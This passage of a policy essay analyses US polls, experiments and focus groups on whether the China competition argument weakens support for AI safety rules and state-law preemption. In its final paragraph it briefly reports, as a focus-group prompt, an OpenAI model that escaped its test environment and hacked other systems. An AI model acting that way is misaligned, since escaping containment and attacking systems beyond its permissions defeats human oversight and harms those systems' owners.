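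Public Citizen, also a campaign group, used the AI Policy Institute's 2024 poll selectively. It cited the poll as proof that Americans overwhelmingly reject competition with China as a reason to leave AI unregulated. It pointed to the 75% of both parties who preferred a careful approach over being the "first country" with extremely powerful AI, but omitted the question that did name China, where the result was 50% to 23%.

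Campaigners' bias cannot explain the whole pattern, though. Gallup's partner wants America to win the technological competition, and Gingrich's pollsters were looking for the effect of the Chinese threat, yet both polls found more support for restraint than for speed.

### Experiments on the China argument

A randomised experiment would be better evidence than comparisons between polls. Researchers would give the China argument to a random half of the participants, then ask everyone about the same safety rule. Nobody appears to have published one.

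The closest experiment on AI dates from 2018. In GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, researchers randomly assigned people to read one of three short news articles or none. One article urged America to invest heavily to stay ahead of China. The other two, one quoting Elon Musk and the other Stephen Hawking, warned that an arms race could lead to a catastrophic war. The researchers then asked participants about military AI spending and about cooperation with China, including on common safety standards.

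The article about staying ahead had little effect on readers' views. Only the Musk article had a clear effect, reducing agreement with military spending by 27%. But the researchers had already told everyone, including people who read no article, that an AI arms race was beginning, so a further appeal to beat China may have added little. The experiment also didn't test support for domestic safety rules.

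An experiment on competition law also suggests that the argument could work. *International economic relations and American support for antitrust policy* found that participants were especially concerned about putting American companies at a disadvantage to foreign ones. When the government used competition law against foreign companies, support for strong laws rose among highly nationalistic people and fell among less nationalistic people.

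Toscano and Stone (2026), in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, tested political messages for the Institute for Family Studies, a group that campaigns against preemption. They surveyed almost 6,200 Americans, with larger samples in six states. One message, which they took from David Sacks without naming him, called for removing red tape to "help our companies win". 35% agreed with it and 21% disagreed, so the idea of winning has some appeal, but the message did not mention China or ask anyone to give up a safety rule.

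They also ran a randomised experiment in which each person considered a Democratic or Republican candidate with one of three positions on AI. Candidates who backed limits on state AI laws lost support in the six states, though Republicans nationally were fairly neutral. The evidence is limited because the experiment varied the policy but not the argument for it, and because people are bad at predicting their own votes.

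The University of Maryland surveyed 1,202 adults in the two weeks after the White House published its AI Action Plan, and showed them arguments from both sides before asking their opinion. The questions covered AI that makes important decisions about people, for instance in health care and hiring. Between 59% and 69% found the arguments against regulation convincing, including the argument that caution would hurt innovation, while 77% to 84% found the arguments for regulation convincing.

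The Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that, in the end, 79% wanted such AI to pass a government test before use, including 84% of Republicans and 81% of Democrats. The figure was 81% in March 2024, before DeepSeek's R1 made the China argument much more prominent. Support for a treaty banning weapons that fire without human control fell further, from 81% to 74%. One argument against the treaty, that enemies could gain an advantage, is close to the China argument and may have had some effect, but three-quarters of Republicans still wanted the treaty.

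### Republican voters and agreements with China

Pew found that 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats considered American leadership in AI extremely or very important. The parties differed much less on domestic rules. In the AI Policy Institute's June survey, 72% of both Republicans and Democrats supported mandatory safety tests before release.

Democrats and Republicans differ more on international cooperation. In the May 2026 Fox News poll, six in ten Democrats wanted to coordinate AI regulation with other countries, while six in ten Republicans wanted America to act alone. Distrust of China is one likely reason. In the Gingrich poll, 82% of Republicans and 66% of Democrats did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to keep an agreement limiting AI.

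The consultancy Engagious held focus groups in July and August 2026 to find persuasive messages for AI safety. In *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), Engagious reports that some conservative men worried that if America regulated itself, nothing would make China do the same. That is the fourth step of the China argument, but most of these men supported a binding international agreement instead of no rules. Focus groups are too small to show how common this view is.

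*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey in seven countries, found that support for regulating AI was highest in China, Britain and the United States, so the Chinese public may not be the obstacle to regulation.

### Why officials could listen to a different argument

If most voters preferred safety rules, the China argument must have worked mainly on officials, where it worked at all. Officials hear more from lobbyists and defence experts than most voters do, and many are responsible for national security. Samm Sacks of New America called the argument's influence on them an "open secret" in Washington, telling Transformer that people could "attach the word China to anything" and get it done. But she overstated the case, since Congress twice declined to preempt state AI laws despite warnings about China.

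Abiri finds broad agreement in both parties that China must not dominate AI, but Democrats argued that good guardrails could promote innovation. Officials in both parties had therefore accepted the idea of a race with China, but the view that rules should go was more common among Republican officials. But Trump voters opposed putting preemption in the defence bill by 43% to 25% in a November 2025 poll that Public Citizen cites.

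Politicians could ignore these preferences because few people voted on them. Even in a poll of 3,008 registered voters from May and June 2026, only 6% put AI among their two most important issues, though 27% thought it was likely to cause human extinction (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). If voters were choosing based on prices or immigration, a legislator could oppose a popular safety rule at little risk, while a technology company might later reward or punish the legislator for the vote.

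Low interest also makes the polls a less reliable guide to what people would think after a long campaign. Many respondents had probably never considered a trade-off between AI safety and competition with China until a pollster described one. The 16-point shift in the Gingrich poll suggests that some support for limits was shallow.

Opinion can also move towards regulation. In the first round of Engagious's focus groups, warnings from AI executives did not persuade conservatives that catastrophic risks were plausible. In the second, participants found the risks much more credible after moderators described an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment and hacked other systems. Most had not heard about the incident before. In the AI Policy Institute's June survey, 74% expected AI to become a more important political issue, and candidates campaigned on it in the 2026 elections.
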